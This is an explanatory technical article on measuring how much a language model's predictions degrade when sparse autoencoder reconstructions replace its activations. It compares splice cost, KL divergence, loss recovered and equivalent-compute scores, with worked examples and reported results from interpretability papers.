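# Loss from running a language model on sparse autoencoder reconstructions

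## What it means to splice a reconstruction into a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs on language models in the hope that each direction stands for something the model works with, such as a sentiment or the language of the text, so that a person could tell from the active directions what the model is computing at that point. The SAE's approximation of an activation is called its reconstruction, and it always differs somewhat from the original.

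Splicing is one way to test whether the difference matters. It replaces the original with the copy and runs the rest of the model on the copy. The model then usually predicts text less well, and the increase in its prediction error is called the splice cost. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists reconstruction errors among the field's persistent and poorly understood problems.

### From text to next-token probabilities

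*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this research still uses, the vector has 768 numbers.

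*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. Each token position has its own residual stream, a vector that starts out as the embedding. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, a plain feed-forward network). Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, while MLP layers work on each position separately. At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and later layers can use the results of earlier ones only through the stream.

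After the last block, the model converts the final vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives the model's next-token probabilities, which sum to one. An activation is any intermediate vector the model computes.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Cross-entropy measures how well the model's predictions match the text. It is the average of −ln p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. At a single position, a probability of 1 gives 0 nats, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6.

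Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the spliced model's predictions with the original model's, without using the true token. If P is the original model's probability for a token and Q is the spliced model's, the divergence of Q from P is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and positive otherwise.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, the text so far is "She poured the milk into the", and the next token is "cup".

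| Next token | Original model (P) | Spliced model (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| cup (true) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| bowl | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| sink | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Cross-entropy is −ln 0.50 = 0.693 nats before the splice and 0.693 after it, so the splice cost at this position is zero. The KL divergence is

0.50 × ln(0.50/0.50) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.10) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.40) = 0 + 0.555 − 0.139 = 0.416 nats.

The spliced model has swapped the probabilities of the bowl and the sink, and cross-entropy does not register it at all.

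If the true next token had been "bowl", the splice would have raised cross-entropy by 1.386 nats, and if it had been "sink", the splice would have lowered it by the same amount. Weighting these changes by the original model's probabilities gives 0.40 × 1.386 − 0.10 × 1.386 = 0.416 nats, which is again the KL divergence. In general, KL divergence is the expected increase in cross-entropy if the next token follows the original model's probabilities. Real text doesn't follow them exactly, so the measured increase generally differs from the KL divergence. A splice can even improve the prediction of a single token by chance, and over a long text these gains offset some of the losses in the average change in cross-entropy. KL divergence is never negative at any position, so no such offsetting occurs when it is averaged.

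### How a sparse autoencoder makes its copy

Write x for an activation with n numbers. The SAE's first layer, the encoder, computes

f = σ(Ex + b),

where E is a matrix of learned weights, b a learned offset, and σ a function that sets most of the entries to zero. The list f has one entry for each of the M directions in the dictionary, and M is normally much larger than n. The second layer, the decoder, computes the reconstruction

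x̂ = Df + c.

The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary directions and c is another learned offset, so x̂ is c plus a weighted sum of the directions with nonzero entries in f. Dictionary sizes vary widely. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,072 directions for GPT-2's 768 numbers, while Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million for GPT-4.

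Training adjusts the SAE's weights to make the following loss small on average over a large stock of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as the SAE uses more directions, and λ sets its weight. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a given training method and dictionary size, a sparser description typically means a less accurate copy.

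SAE designs differ mostly in σ:

- ReLU sets negative scores to zero. It usually comes with a penalty on the sum of the entries of f (the L1 penalty), which has the side effect of shrinking the entries that should stay large.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty term.
- JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each direction, and its penalty counts the active directions themselves.

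For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, x = (3, 0.5), and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With both offsets set to zero, the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with x, which gives 3, 0.5 and 2.2. A TopK SAE with k = 1 keeps only the largest score, 3, so the reconstruction is x̂ = (3, 0). The reconstruction error, x̂ − x, is (0, −0.5). Its squared length is 0.25, under 3% of the squared length of x.

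Two numbers describe how an SAE performs on a whole dataset. L0 is the average number of directions active per token. Variance explained is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions reproduce. It equals one minus the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by what it would be if every x̂ were the dataset's mean activation.

Variance explained can make an SAE's reconstructions look much more accurate than they are. In some models, a single direction of activation space carries nearly all the variance because a few tokens have enormous activations along it. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, where that direction holds about 99.9% of the variance. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Because the other directions hold only about 0.1% of the total, missing a third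 of their variance barely lowers the overall score.

### One splice, step by step

A splice needs a trained SAE, a language model whose weights stay fixed throughout, and a text that the SAE did not train on. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write the procedure out as equations. In words it goes like this:

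1. Run the unmodified model on the text and record its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run the model again up to layer l, the layer whose activations the SAE learned to copy, and take the activation x at each position.
3. Encode x into the sparse list f.
4. Decode f into the reconstruction x̂.
5. Put x̂ where x was and run the remaining layers on it, up to the final softmax.
6. Compare the new probabilities with the recorded ones. The rise in cross-entropy is the splice cost, and the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is the other common measure.

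Step 5 normally happens at every position in the text at once. Attention layers carry information forward, so the prediction at each position depends on the copies at that position and all earlier ones.

The activation can come from different places in a block. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of the Gemma 3 models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP layer. An attention or MLP output is one term in the running sum that makes up the residual stream, so a splice there leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. A splice in the residual stream replaces the whole sum, including the original embedding, so later layers receive only what the dictionary could reconstruct.

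Delisle and Tan ran the first seven of GPT-2's twelve blocks as usual, replaced the residual stream with a reconstruction from 64 active directions, and ran the last five blocks on that. On 17,558 predictions of Wikipedia text, cross-entropy rose from 3.958 nats to 4.038, an increase of 0.081. Because cross-entropy is the average negative log of the true token's probability, this means the geometric mean of that probability fell by about 8%. With the same set-up and 64 active directions at the middle block, cross-entropy rose by 0.080 nats in Gemma-2-9B, 0.108 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.238 in Pythia-6.9B. The increase in Pythia-6.9B corresponds to a fall of about 21% in the true token's probability.

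Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the increase in loss from splicing "delta LM loss", as do McDougall and colleagues. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and other work rescale it into a fraction called loss recovered. Some researchers also add the reconstruction error back in after the SAE, which restores the original output exactly, so the loss does not change.

### Why closeness in activation space is not enough

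Researchers splice reconstructions into the model because they want a description of what the model uses, and the training loss measures only how close the reconstructions are to the original activations. Squared error weights every direction of activation space equally, whether or not any later layer depends on it. In the toy case, the SAE dropped the second number because it was small. That was right if no later layer uses the number, but if a later layer relies on it to tell the bowl from the sink, an error of less than 3% has removed everything the choice depended on.

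Braun and colleagues make this argument against standard SAE training and support it with experiments. They trained an ordinary SAE on GPT-2's residual stream and another to minimize the KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs, both with a sparsity penalty. The ordinary SAE needed 69.4 active directions per token to keep the increase in loss to 0.145 nats. The other kept it to 0.144 with 27.5, although its reconstructions were much further from the original activations. A good part of what the ordinary SAE encoded therefore did little for the model's predictions, and it would be hard to learn this from squared error alone.

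A small increase in loss after splicing is not conclusive either. With the second SAE, the activations in the layers after the splice also strayed further from their usual values, which led Braun and colleagues to worry that the model was computing similar outputs in a different way. Giving up sparsity can also reduce the increase in loss. A perfect copy of the activations adds no loss, whatever the dictionary looks like, and Gao and colleagues note that copying becomes trivial as the number of active directions approaches the length of the activation vector. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore plot the increase in loss against L0 and compare SAEs at equal sparsity. Even that comparison can mislead in principle, because, as Gao and colleagues observe, an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own direction, with an L0 of one and no error, yet explain nothing about the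 model.

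## How the damage is scored

Researchers score a splice in four main ways, and the same splice can look harmless on one score and very damaging on another. In an invented example, a model predicts some text with a loss of 2 nats per token (loss here always means cross-entropy). A splice in the residual stream raises the loss to 3. Zeroing the residual stream at the same layer instead, at every position, raises it to 13.

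### Splice cost

The damage is scored as the spliced loss minus the original loss, which is 3 − 2 = 1 nat in the example. An increase of 1 nat divides the geometric mean probability of the true token by e (about 2.72), so here it falls from 13.5% to 5.0%. Some papers give perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports that perplexity rose from 25 to 40 when a reconstruction replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a very small model. That is an increase in loss of ln(40/25) = 0.47 nats.

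The increase in loss from splicing in the reconstructions is measured only against the original model, so it is easy to interpret and to compare between layers of one model. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because loss per token depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, and a one-nat increase usually cancels the gains from far more training in a strong model than in a weak one.

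An SAE can leave the model's loss almost unchanged, or even lower it, without describing the activations. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) gives full tables of losses for SAEs on Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B. One ordinary SAE, at the attention output of Gemma-7B's last block, had an L0 that rounded to 0.0. Almost none of its directions were ever active, so it produced practically the same vector for every token. Replacing the attention output with this nearly constant vector lowered the loss on the evaluation text by 0.11 nats, from 2.543 to 2.429.

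### KL divergence

KL divergence would have shown that change, because it is positive whenever the spliced model's probabilities differ from the original model's. It can't be calculated from the three losses in the example, because on real text it need not equal the splice cost.

Some papers rescale it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the formula

KL score = 1 − KL(original, spliced) / KL(original, zero-ablated),

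so that a perfect reconstruction scores 1 and zeroing the residual stream scores 0. If the divergence in the example were 1.1 nats for the splice and 11 for the zeroed stream, the score would be 90%.

Researchers disagree about whether KL divergence or cross-entropy is the better measure. In his post *sae reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee uses both but favors KL divergence. He argues that a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probability of every token, and cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the actual next token.

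One argument for cross-entropy is that part of a model's output may be noise, which nobody needs to explain or preserve. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, which presents a method for testing explanations of what a model does, gives the example of a model with random, untrained weights. Nothing interesting happens inside such a model, but it still outputs specific probabilities. Reproducing all of them would require explaining the noise, while explaining the average loss would not. With an SAE, if the spliced model gives the true token a much lower probability than the original model did, the reconstruction has probably lost something the original had learned. It is much less clear that anything of interest is lost when two wrong tokens swap probabilities.

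The noise argument has some force, but the formula for KL divergence already weakens it. Each token's term, P × ln(P/Q), is weighted by the original model's probability P, so changes to tokens with low P, where one would expect much of the noise, add almost nothing to the sum. Halving the probability of a token with P = 0.4 contributes 0.28 nats, while halving one with P = 0.0001 contributes 0.00007.

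Cross-entropy also misses changes that matter to an interpretability researcher. Suppose the original model puts 90% on a false answer, and the spliced model moves that 90% to a different false answer. The loss does not change, but someone using the SAE to find out why the original model makes its mistake would be studying a model that makes a different one. KL divergence therefore seems the better default for judging whether a reconstruction preserves the information the model uses, with cross-entropy as a check on whether the changes make predictions worse. Neither measure provides a noise floor, meaning the divergence that an unimportant change would produce.

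Both are also hard to compare across models of different strength. Many next tokens are easy to predict, so a strong model could lose most of its internal computation and still get the common continuations roughly right. The same divergence may therefore reflect much more damage in a large model than in a small one.

### Loss recovered

Loss recovered sets the splice cost against the damage from removing the activation altogether:

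loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (ablated loss − original loss).

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes calculating the score from three forward passes over the same text: one with the original activations, one with the reconstructions and one with zeros. In the example, the score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

The loss recovered score was in use before it was applied to SAEs. *Causal scrubbing* defines a "% loss recovered" in which 0% is the loss after the labels are shuffled among the model's outputs. The percentage can exceed 100 or be negative, and *Causal scrubbing* describes it as "not very meaningful as a fraction", only an aid for comparing losses.

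Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extended the score to SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity*, using zero ablation as the baseline. They trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of the only MLP layer in a one-block transformer. Replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 4,096 directions raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing them did, so the SAE recovered 79% of the loss added by zeroing. A dictionary with 131,072 directions and a weak sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

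In that setting, zeroing the MLP leaves the embedding and the attention layer in place, so the denominator is roughly what the MLP contributes to prediction, and the score is the share of that contribution that survives. Bricken and colleagues still advised taking the numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of directions, each accounting for less than the last, so a score of 79% could leave far more than 21% of the directions undiscovered. The larger dictionary fits that expectation, since it had 32 times as many directions and still fell 5.5% short of full recovery.

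#### Why the site changes the score

The score's meaning is much less clear when researchers apply the same formula to the residual stream. Zeroing the stream at every position deletes the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added to it. All later layers start from zeros, so the model makes the same prediction for every text. Those layers were never trained on an input of zeros, so the prediction doesn't match a sensible baseline, such as the overall frequency of each token, and can put nearly all the probability on the wrong tokens.

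The loss can therefore go well above that of uniform guessing. Spreading the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000 = 10.8 nats, less than the 13 in the example, and would score 20% by the formula. The effect can be much larger in real models. In the tables of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, zeroing Gemma-7B's residual stream at layer 13 raised the loss from 2.54 nats to 30.36. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of 12.45 nats, and a splice that reduced the model to uniform guessing would score 64%.

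Zeroing the output of one attention or MLP layer usually does much less damage, because the rest of the running sum remains. These three Gated SAEs, which have similar sparsity, are among those that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained at layer 13 of Gemma-7B. A Gated SAE uses one part of its encoder to choose the active directions and another to set their sizes. The original loss was 2.5426 nats for all three.

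| Site | L0 | Splice cost (nats) | Rise from zero ablation (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 31.8 | 0.1057 | 27.8162 | 99.6% |
| MLP output | 36.0 | 0.0107 | 0.0452 | 76.4% |
| Attention output | 28.1 | 0.0051 | 0.0140 | 63.8% |

Of the three SAEs, those that do more damage to the model score better on loss recovered. The residual-stream SAE has the best score but adds twenty times as much loss as the attention SAE, which has the worst. This happens because the denominator in the residual-stream SAE's score is nearly 2,000 times the one in the attention SAE's.

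A simple rule about sites can't correct for it either. In Gemma-7B's last block, zeroing the MLP output alone raised the loss to 26.1 nats. One SAE there added 1.38 nats, more than a hundred times as much as the MLP splice in the table, but still recovered 94% of the loss.

#### Zero, mean or something else

Rajamanoharan and colleagues think that zero ablation is arguably too poor a baseline and that the mean activation is better justified. If replacing every activation with the dataset's mean gives a loss of 8 nats in the example, loss recovered is 1 − 1/6, or 83%, for the same splice that scored 91% with zero ablation.

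They argue for the mean baseline by considering what happens as an SAE becomes sparser. An SAE with no active directions outputs only its constant offset, which is close to the mean activation if the SAE is well trained. This output carries no information about any particular token, so it should score zero, and it does when the mean is the baseline. With zero ablation, it would score (13 − 8)/(13 − 2) = 45% in the example, and every other SAE at the site would also start from 45% instead of zero.

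The mean can be a vector that the model never encounters, though, for example if the activations form a ring with nothing near its center. *Causal scrubbing* also notes that the measured effect can depend on coincidences in the data. If a model happens to produce high answers when one component is set to its mean, ablating that component will seem to help where the model usually guesses too low and hurt where it guesses too high, even if the component is irrelevant to the task. The paper's method instead replaces the activation with one from a randomly chosen other input, which preserves the activation's usual variation. Researchers who use a mean baseline also have to say which data they averaged over.

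Despite their doubts, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported loss recovered as Bricken and colleagues had defined it. They were comparing Gated SAEs with ordinary ones at the same site of the same model, where the original and ablated losses are fixed, so the zero-ablation score, the mean-ablation score and the splice cost are linear functions of one another. In the example, changing the baseline raises the share of loss not recovered from 1/11 to 1/6, and it multiplies that share by the same factor of 11/6 for every other SAE at that site. Switching scores changes the labels on a plot's vertical axis but not the order of the SAEs, so it would not have changed any of their conclusions. They also printed the underlying losses so that readers could convert between scores, and referred readers to *Jumping Ahead*, the later paper that uses the splice cost.

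That defense holds for rankings within a site, but a reader can't tell from "98% of loss recovered" alone how much splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss. The increase is 0.22 nats if zero ablation adds 11 nats, and 0.001 nats if it adds 0.05.

Another similar-sounding score needs no ablation. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) divides the splice cost by the original loss and subtracts the result from one. In the example, that gives 1 − 1/2, or 50%. The post says that its figures are not comparable with the usual loss recovered, and that differences in original loss can distort comparisons between models. So "loss recovered" for the example could be 91%, 83% or 50%, depending on the denominator.

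### Equivalent training compute

Gao and colleagues objected in 2024 that zero ablation of the residual stream is so damaging that even a very poor account of the model's behavior can score highly. They proposed measuring the damage by the amount of pretraining compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the spliced one. When their largest SAE's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's residual stream at a point five-sixths of the way through the network, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with 10% of its compute. Measured against zero ablation, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

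The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Researchers often describe the relation with a scaling law,

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants fitted to a family of models. Solving it for the compute at each of the two losses and dividing gives

equivalent compute = ((original loss − E) / (spliced loss − E))^(1/α).

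With illustrative values of E = 1 and α = 0.15, the example gives (1/2)^6.67, or about 1%. In these terms, a splice that recovers 91% of the loss undoes about 99% of the training.

By the same formula, a given rise in loss does more damage to a better model. With those constants, a rise from 5 nats to 5.5 leaves a model equivalent to one trained with 46% of its original compute, while a rise from 2 to 2.5 leaves one equivalent to 7%. Splice cost treats the two rises as equal, and so does loss recovered if ablation raises the loss by the same amount in both models. Readers of a linear-scale plot of either metric are therefore likely to underestimate the damage to strong models. To work out the true damage from loss recovered, they also need the original and ablated losses.

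The curve is difficult to fit. In the example, lowering the floor E from 1 nat to 0.5 changes the answer from 1% to 3.3%, and raising it to 1.5 changes it to 0.07%. E can't be observed directly, yet varying it by one nat changes the answer roughly fiftyfold. A real fit would be tighter, because A, α and E have to match the measured losses together. It would be tighter still if the family included a model with a loss close to the spliced model's, which would allow interpolation. But besides the SAE and its model, the fit requires a series of smaller models trained in the same way, all measured on the same text.

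This may be why such figures remain rare. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still used the GPT-4 result to show how large the problem was, and newer compute equivalents are hard to find. The 10% figure comes from one SAE at one layer of a model that is now old, so treating it as a constant of the method would be a mistake.

People who accept the figure also disagree about what it implies. Some think it matters less than it seems to, because an SAE's usefulness need not correspond to compute. An SAE might help someone monitor a model for a particular behavior or work out how it handles one narrow task, and the spliced model doesn't have to predict all text as well as the original for either purpose. They argue that researchers should test these uses directly, and also check whether people can find accurate explanations for when each direction is active.

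One objection to judging a dictionary on narrow data is that success there is too easy to get. If the activation were the same vector on every input in a dataset, a dictionary containing just that vector would reconstruct it perfectly with one active direction. But it would explain nothing about the model and would fail on text with different activations. SAEs are trained on broad text, so none is that bad, but a milder form of the problem may persist. If the model relies on a limited set of general mechanisms for all its tasks, a dictionary that does badly on text as a whole may have missed them. Its account of a narrow task may then be wrong in ways that show up only on new inputs.

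How convincing this is depends on whether models work through a limited set of general mechanisms. If a model is closer to a huge collection of separate rules of thumb, an SAE could be right about the ones it has found and lack the others. The compute figure doesn't show which is the case, because it measures how much the splice worsens the model's predictions, not whether the directions in the dictionary are correct. It does undermine the inference from a score of 98.2% that very little of what the model does is left to explain.

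### What recent papers report

The zero-ablation score is still used despite these objections, partly because standard software computes it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, uses loss recovered and L0 as its core metrics and provides KL divergence as an extra. It measures loss recovered on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. It excludes the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text or fill empty space, because some existing SAEs were never trained on them. The results need to be read alongside L0, because a method can recover all the loss without being sparse. For example, *SAEBench* includes as a reference a principal component analysis, which only rotates the activation into new coordinates. It reconstructs every activation perfectly, so splicing in the reconstruction adds no loss, but it uses about as many directions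 per token as the activation has numbers.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* uses the *SAEBench* scores for cross-entropy and KL divergence, both measured relative to zero ablation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* also normalizes by zero ablation, and reports the result alongside the length of the reconstruction error relative to the activation. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) pairs the *SAEBench* cross-entropy score with variance explained, which can mislead for different reasons. Other work, for example the Gemma Scope 2 report, uses the raw increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction. To compare two of these papers, a reader has to check which score each one uses, at which site, and whether it reports the original and ablated losses needed for conversion.

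*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is never trained. These versions did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL divergence. A version whose decoder could change only slightly came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. If dictionary directions that have barely moved from where they started can do that well, a good score is weak evidence that training has found the directions the model uses.

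End-to-end SAEs, the kind Braun and colleagues used, are trained to match the model's output. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), they reached cross-entropy scores similar to those of other SAEs but did notably worse on several *SAEBench* tests of the individual directions. One test removes the directions linked to a confounding trait, such as gender in a classifier that should detect profession, and checks whether the classifier stops relying on that trait. Another removes the directions linked to one class of text and checks whether performance drops only for that class. Two SAEs can thus do about equal damage when spliced into the model and still differ a good deal in how well their directions isolate anything a person would want to find.

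## Why a small reconstruction error can cost a lot of loss

When an SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's original activations, the increase in loss depends on both the direction and the squared length of the reconstruction error. Of these, ordinary SAE training minimizes only the squared length.

### How a small error changes the output

Write δ for the reconstruction error x̂ − x at one position, and consider the loss on a single prediction. To second order,

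change in loss ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Each entry of the gradient g is the rate at which the loss rises as one number in the activation rises. The matrix H holds the second derivatives, which describe the loss's curvature. Halving the error δ halves gᵀδ but quarters the curvature term, so gᵀδ is usually the larger term when the error is very small. gᵀδ can be negative, in which case the splice improves that prediction.

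KL divergence has no first-order term. It is zero when the error is zero and never negative, so it has a minimum there and its slope is zero. *An Introduction to Zero-Order Optimization Techniques for Robotics* (2025) derives what remains, which for an activation error is

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F is the Fisher matrix of the next-token distribution with respect to the activation. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives the same term, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out, and the two orders differ only beyond this approximation.

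F depends on how the remaining layers turn the error into changes in the tokens' scores. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each number in the activation changes each score, so that a small error changes the scores by s = Jδ. *JuDi* (2026), a paper on decoding, gives a formula that amounts to

KL ≈ ½ × the sum of pᵢpⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)² over all pairs of tokens,

where pᵢ is the original model's probability for token i. An error is costly if it changes the gap between the scores of two tokens that both have substantial probability. It is cheap if the later layers cancel it, if it raises all the scores equally, or if it affects only tokens that the model has all but ruled out.

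KL divergence is the expected rise in loss when the next token is drawn from the model's own probabilities. Under those probabilities, the gᵀδ terms must therefore average to zero across the possible next tokens, and H must average to F. On real text, the gᵀδ terms cancel only partly.

For a splice at every position, the same formulas hold if δ lists all the errors up to the prediction end to end.

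In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) checked the KL formula by making small changes to activations in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

### Two errors of equal length

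Suppose that the model gives "cup" and "bowl" a probability of 0.45 each and "sink" 0.10, and that the activation has only two numbers. Raising the first number by 1 raises the score of "cup" by 2 and lowers the score of "bowl" by 2. Raising the second number by 1 raises the score of "sink" by 1 and does nothing else. The sum over pairs then gives

F = [3.6, 0; 0, 0.09].

The errors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) both have a squared length of 0.01, so SAE training penalizes them equally. They cause KL divergences of ½ × 3.6 × 0.01 = 0.018 nats and ½ × 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.00045 nats, a forty-fold difference. The first divergence is larger because the first error changes the relative probabilities of the two likely tokens, while the second error affects only an unlikely token.

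The gᵀδ term can make the loss on a single prediction change by much more than the KL divergence. The error (0.1, 0) lowers the loss by 0.182 nats if the next token is "cup" and raises it by 0.218 nats if the next token is "bowl".

All this holds only for small errors. In the example, the exact divergence is easy to calculate for longer ones too:

| Length of error | Exact KL, first number | ½δᵀFδ, first number | Exact KL, second number | ½δᵀFδ, second number |
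|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0179 | 0.018 | 0.00046 | 0.00045 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 7.2 | 0.294 | 0.18 |

At a length of 2, the approximation is more than twice the true value for the first number and well below the true value for the second. The true ratio between the two has dropped from about 39 to 11. An SAE that misses 14% of the variance typically makes errors about 37% as long as the activation's distance from its mean, and in real models, errors of that length can have effects that ½δᵀFδ does not predict. The formula is therefore better for explaining why direction matters than for calculating how much a particular splice raises the loss.

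### How uneven real models are

In trained models, F is far from uniform. Picozzi measured how sensitive the output is to the final activation, in standardized coordinates, for models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. From the 2nd to the 80th most sensitive direction, sensitivity fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank. An error along the 80th direction would therefore produce about a fortieth of the divergence produced by an error of the same length along the 2nd. An error of that length in a random direction would produce close to the average divergence over all directions.

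Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, found strong unevenness at GPT-2's intermediate layers as well. They also tested whether F is useful for changes large enough to alter a model's behavior, by pushing activations to make a model prefer, for example, "runs" to "run" and measuring how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. For the same shift in preference, using F to choose the push reduced this side effect by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B, compared with a push that treated all directions alike. So F remains informative for deliberate changes this large, although Wang and colleagues recalculated the direction as they went, which a splice does not do.

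Squared error also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In the two-number example, multiplying the second number by 10 and dividing the weights that read it by 10 would leave the model's predictions exactly the same. But an error of 0.1 in that number would become 1, and its square would be a hundred times larger. Training an SAE on the rescaled activations would penalize errors in that number much more, even though it hardly matters. Picozzi points out more generally that if later weights compensate for an invertible linear change of coordinates, the change can alter the distances between activations without altering the model's behavior. The KL divergence caused by a given error is the same in all such coordinates.

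An SAE with a limited number of active directions has to leave some error in its reconstruction, and squared error only partly determines where that error falls. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same L0 yet preserve different information. In the proof's two-dimensional example, each reconstruction distorts a different coordinate and leaves the other intact, so a linear readout (a weighted sum that predicts some property from the activation) can work well on one reconstruction and badly on the other.

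Deshpande used this freedom on GPT-2 by adding a training term that protects linear readouts in general. The readouts' average distortion fell by 10.6% to 11.4%, while the squared error barely changed. This result is better evidence of what information the reconstructions contain than of how much loss they add when spliced into the model, because Deshpande refitted the readouts to each reconstruction, whereas the model's later layers have fixed weights.

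### When a smaller error does mean less loss

If an SAE's errors shrink but keep the same mix of directions, ½δᵀFδ shrinks in proportion to the squared error. Squared error should therefore predict the increase in loss fairly well among SAEs whose errors have a similar mix of directions.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the dictionary size. They found that KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy both closely followed a power law in the squared error, so halving the error reduced each by a constant factor. Squared error is therefore probably enough for choosing between SAEs that differ only in size, and it takes less compute because it needs no further run of the language model.

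The relation between squared error and loss no longer holds when something other than dictionary size changes. With 128 active directions on GPT-2, TopK SAEs increased loss less than SAEs with other activation functions at the same squared error. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPT-4, but were less confident in those runs. When they let trained TopK SAEs use many more active directions than in training, the squared error became substantially worse, but the loss worsened less.

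Squared error also had no clear relation to loss across GPT-2's layers. At most layers, the reconstruction of a text's first token was unusually accurate relative to the size of the activation, yet splicing it in did more damage than at other positions. At those layers, the first token's activation is more than ten times as long as the others, so an error that is small in proportion can still be large in absolute terms.

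### Massive activations and variance explained

Massive activations are enormous outlier values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, most often the first. Early MLP layers write them into the residual stream, and later attention heads use those tokens as attention sinks, attending to them when no other token is more useful.

Massive activations stretch the data along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia-160M, its share was 5% in the embeddings, 93% after the fourth block and 6% after the final normalization. Leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share in GPT-2 from 97% to 4%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7% because massive activations also occur at later tokens.

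Their effect on variance explained follows from a short calculation. Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance, U₁ the fraction of variance unexplained along PC1, and U₂ the fraction unexplained in all other directions together. PC1 is perpendicular to the rest, so the squared errors add:

U = w₁U₁ + (1 − w₁)U₂,

where U is the fraction unexplained overall. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, the error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total squared error. Dropping the first term gives

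U₂ / U ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁).

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ was 99.888%, which gives a factor of 893. The measured ratio was 891.5. This is why the SAEs for Qwen could score well overall while missing a third of the variance outside PC1. The factor is 32 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B.

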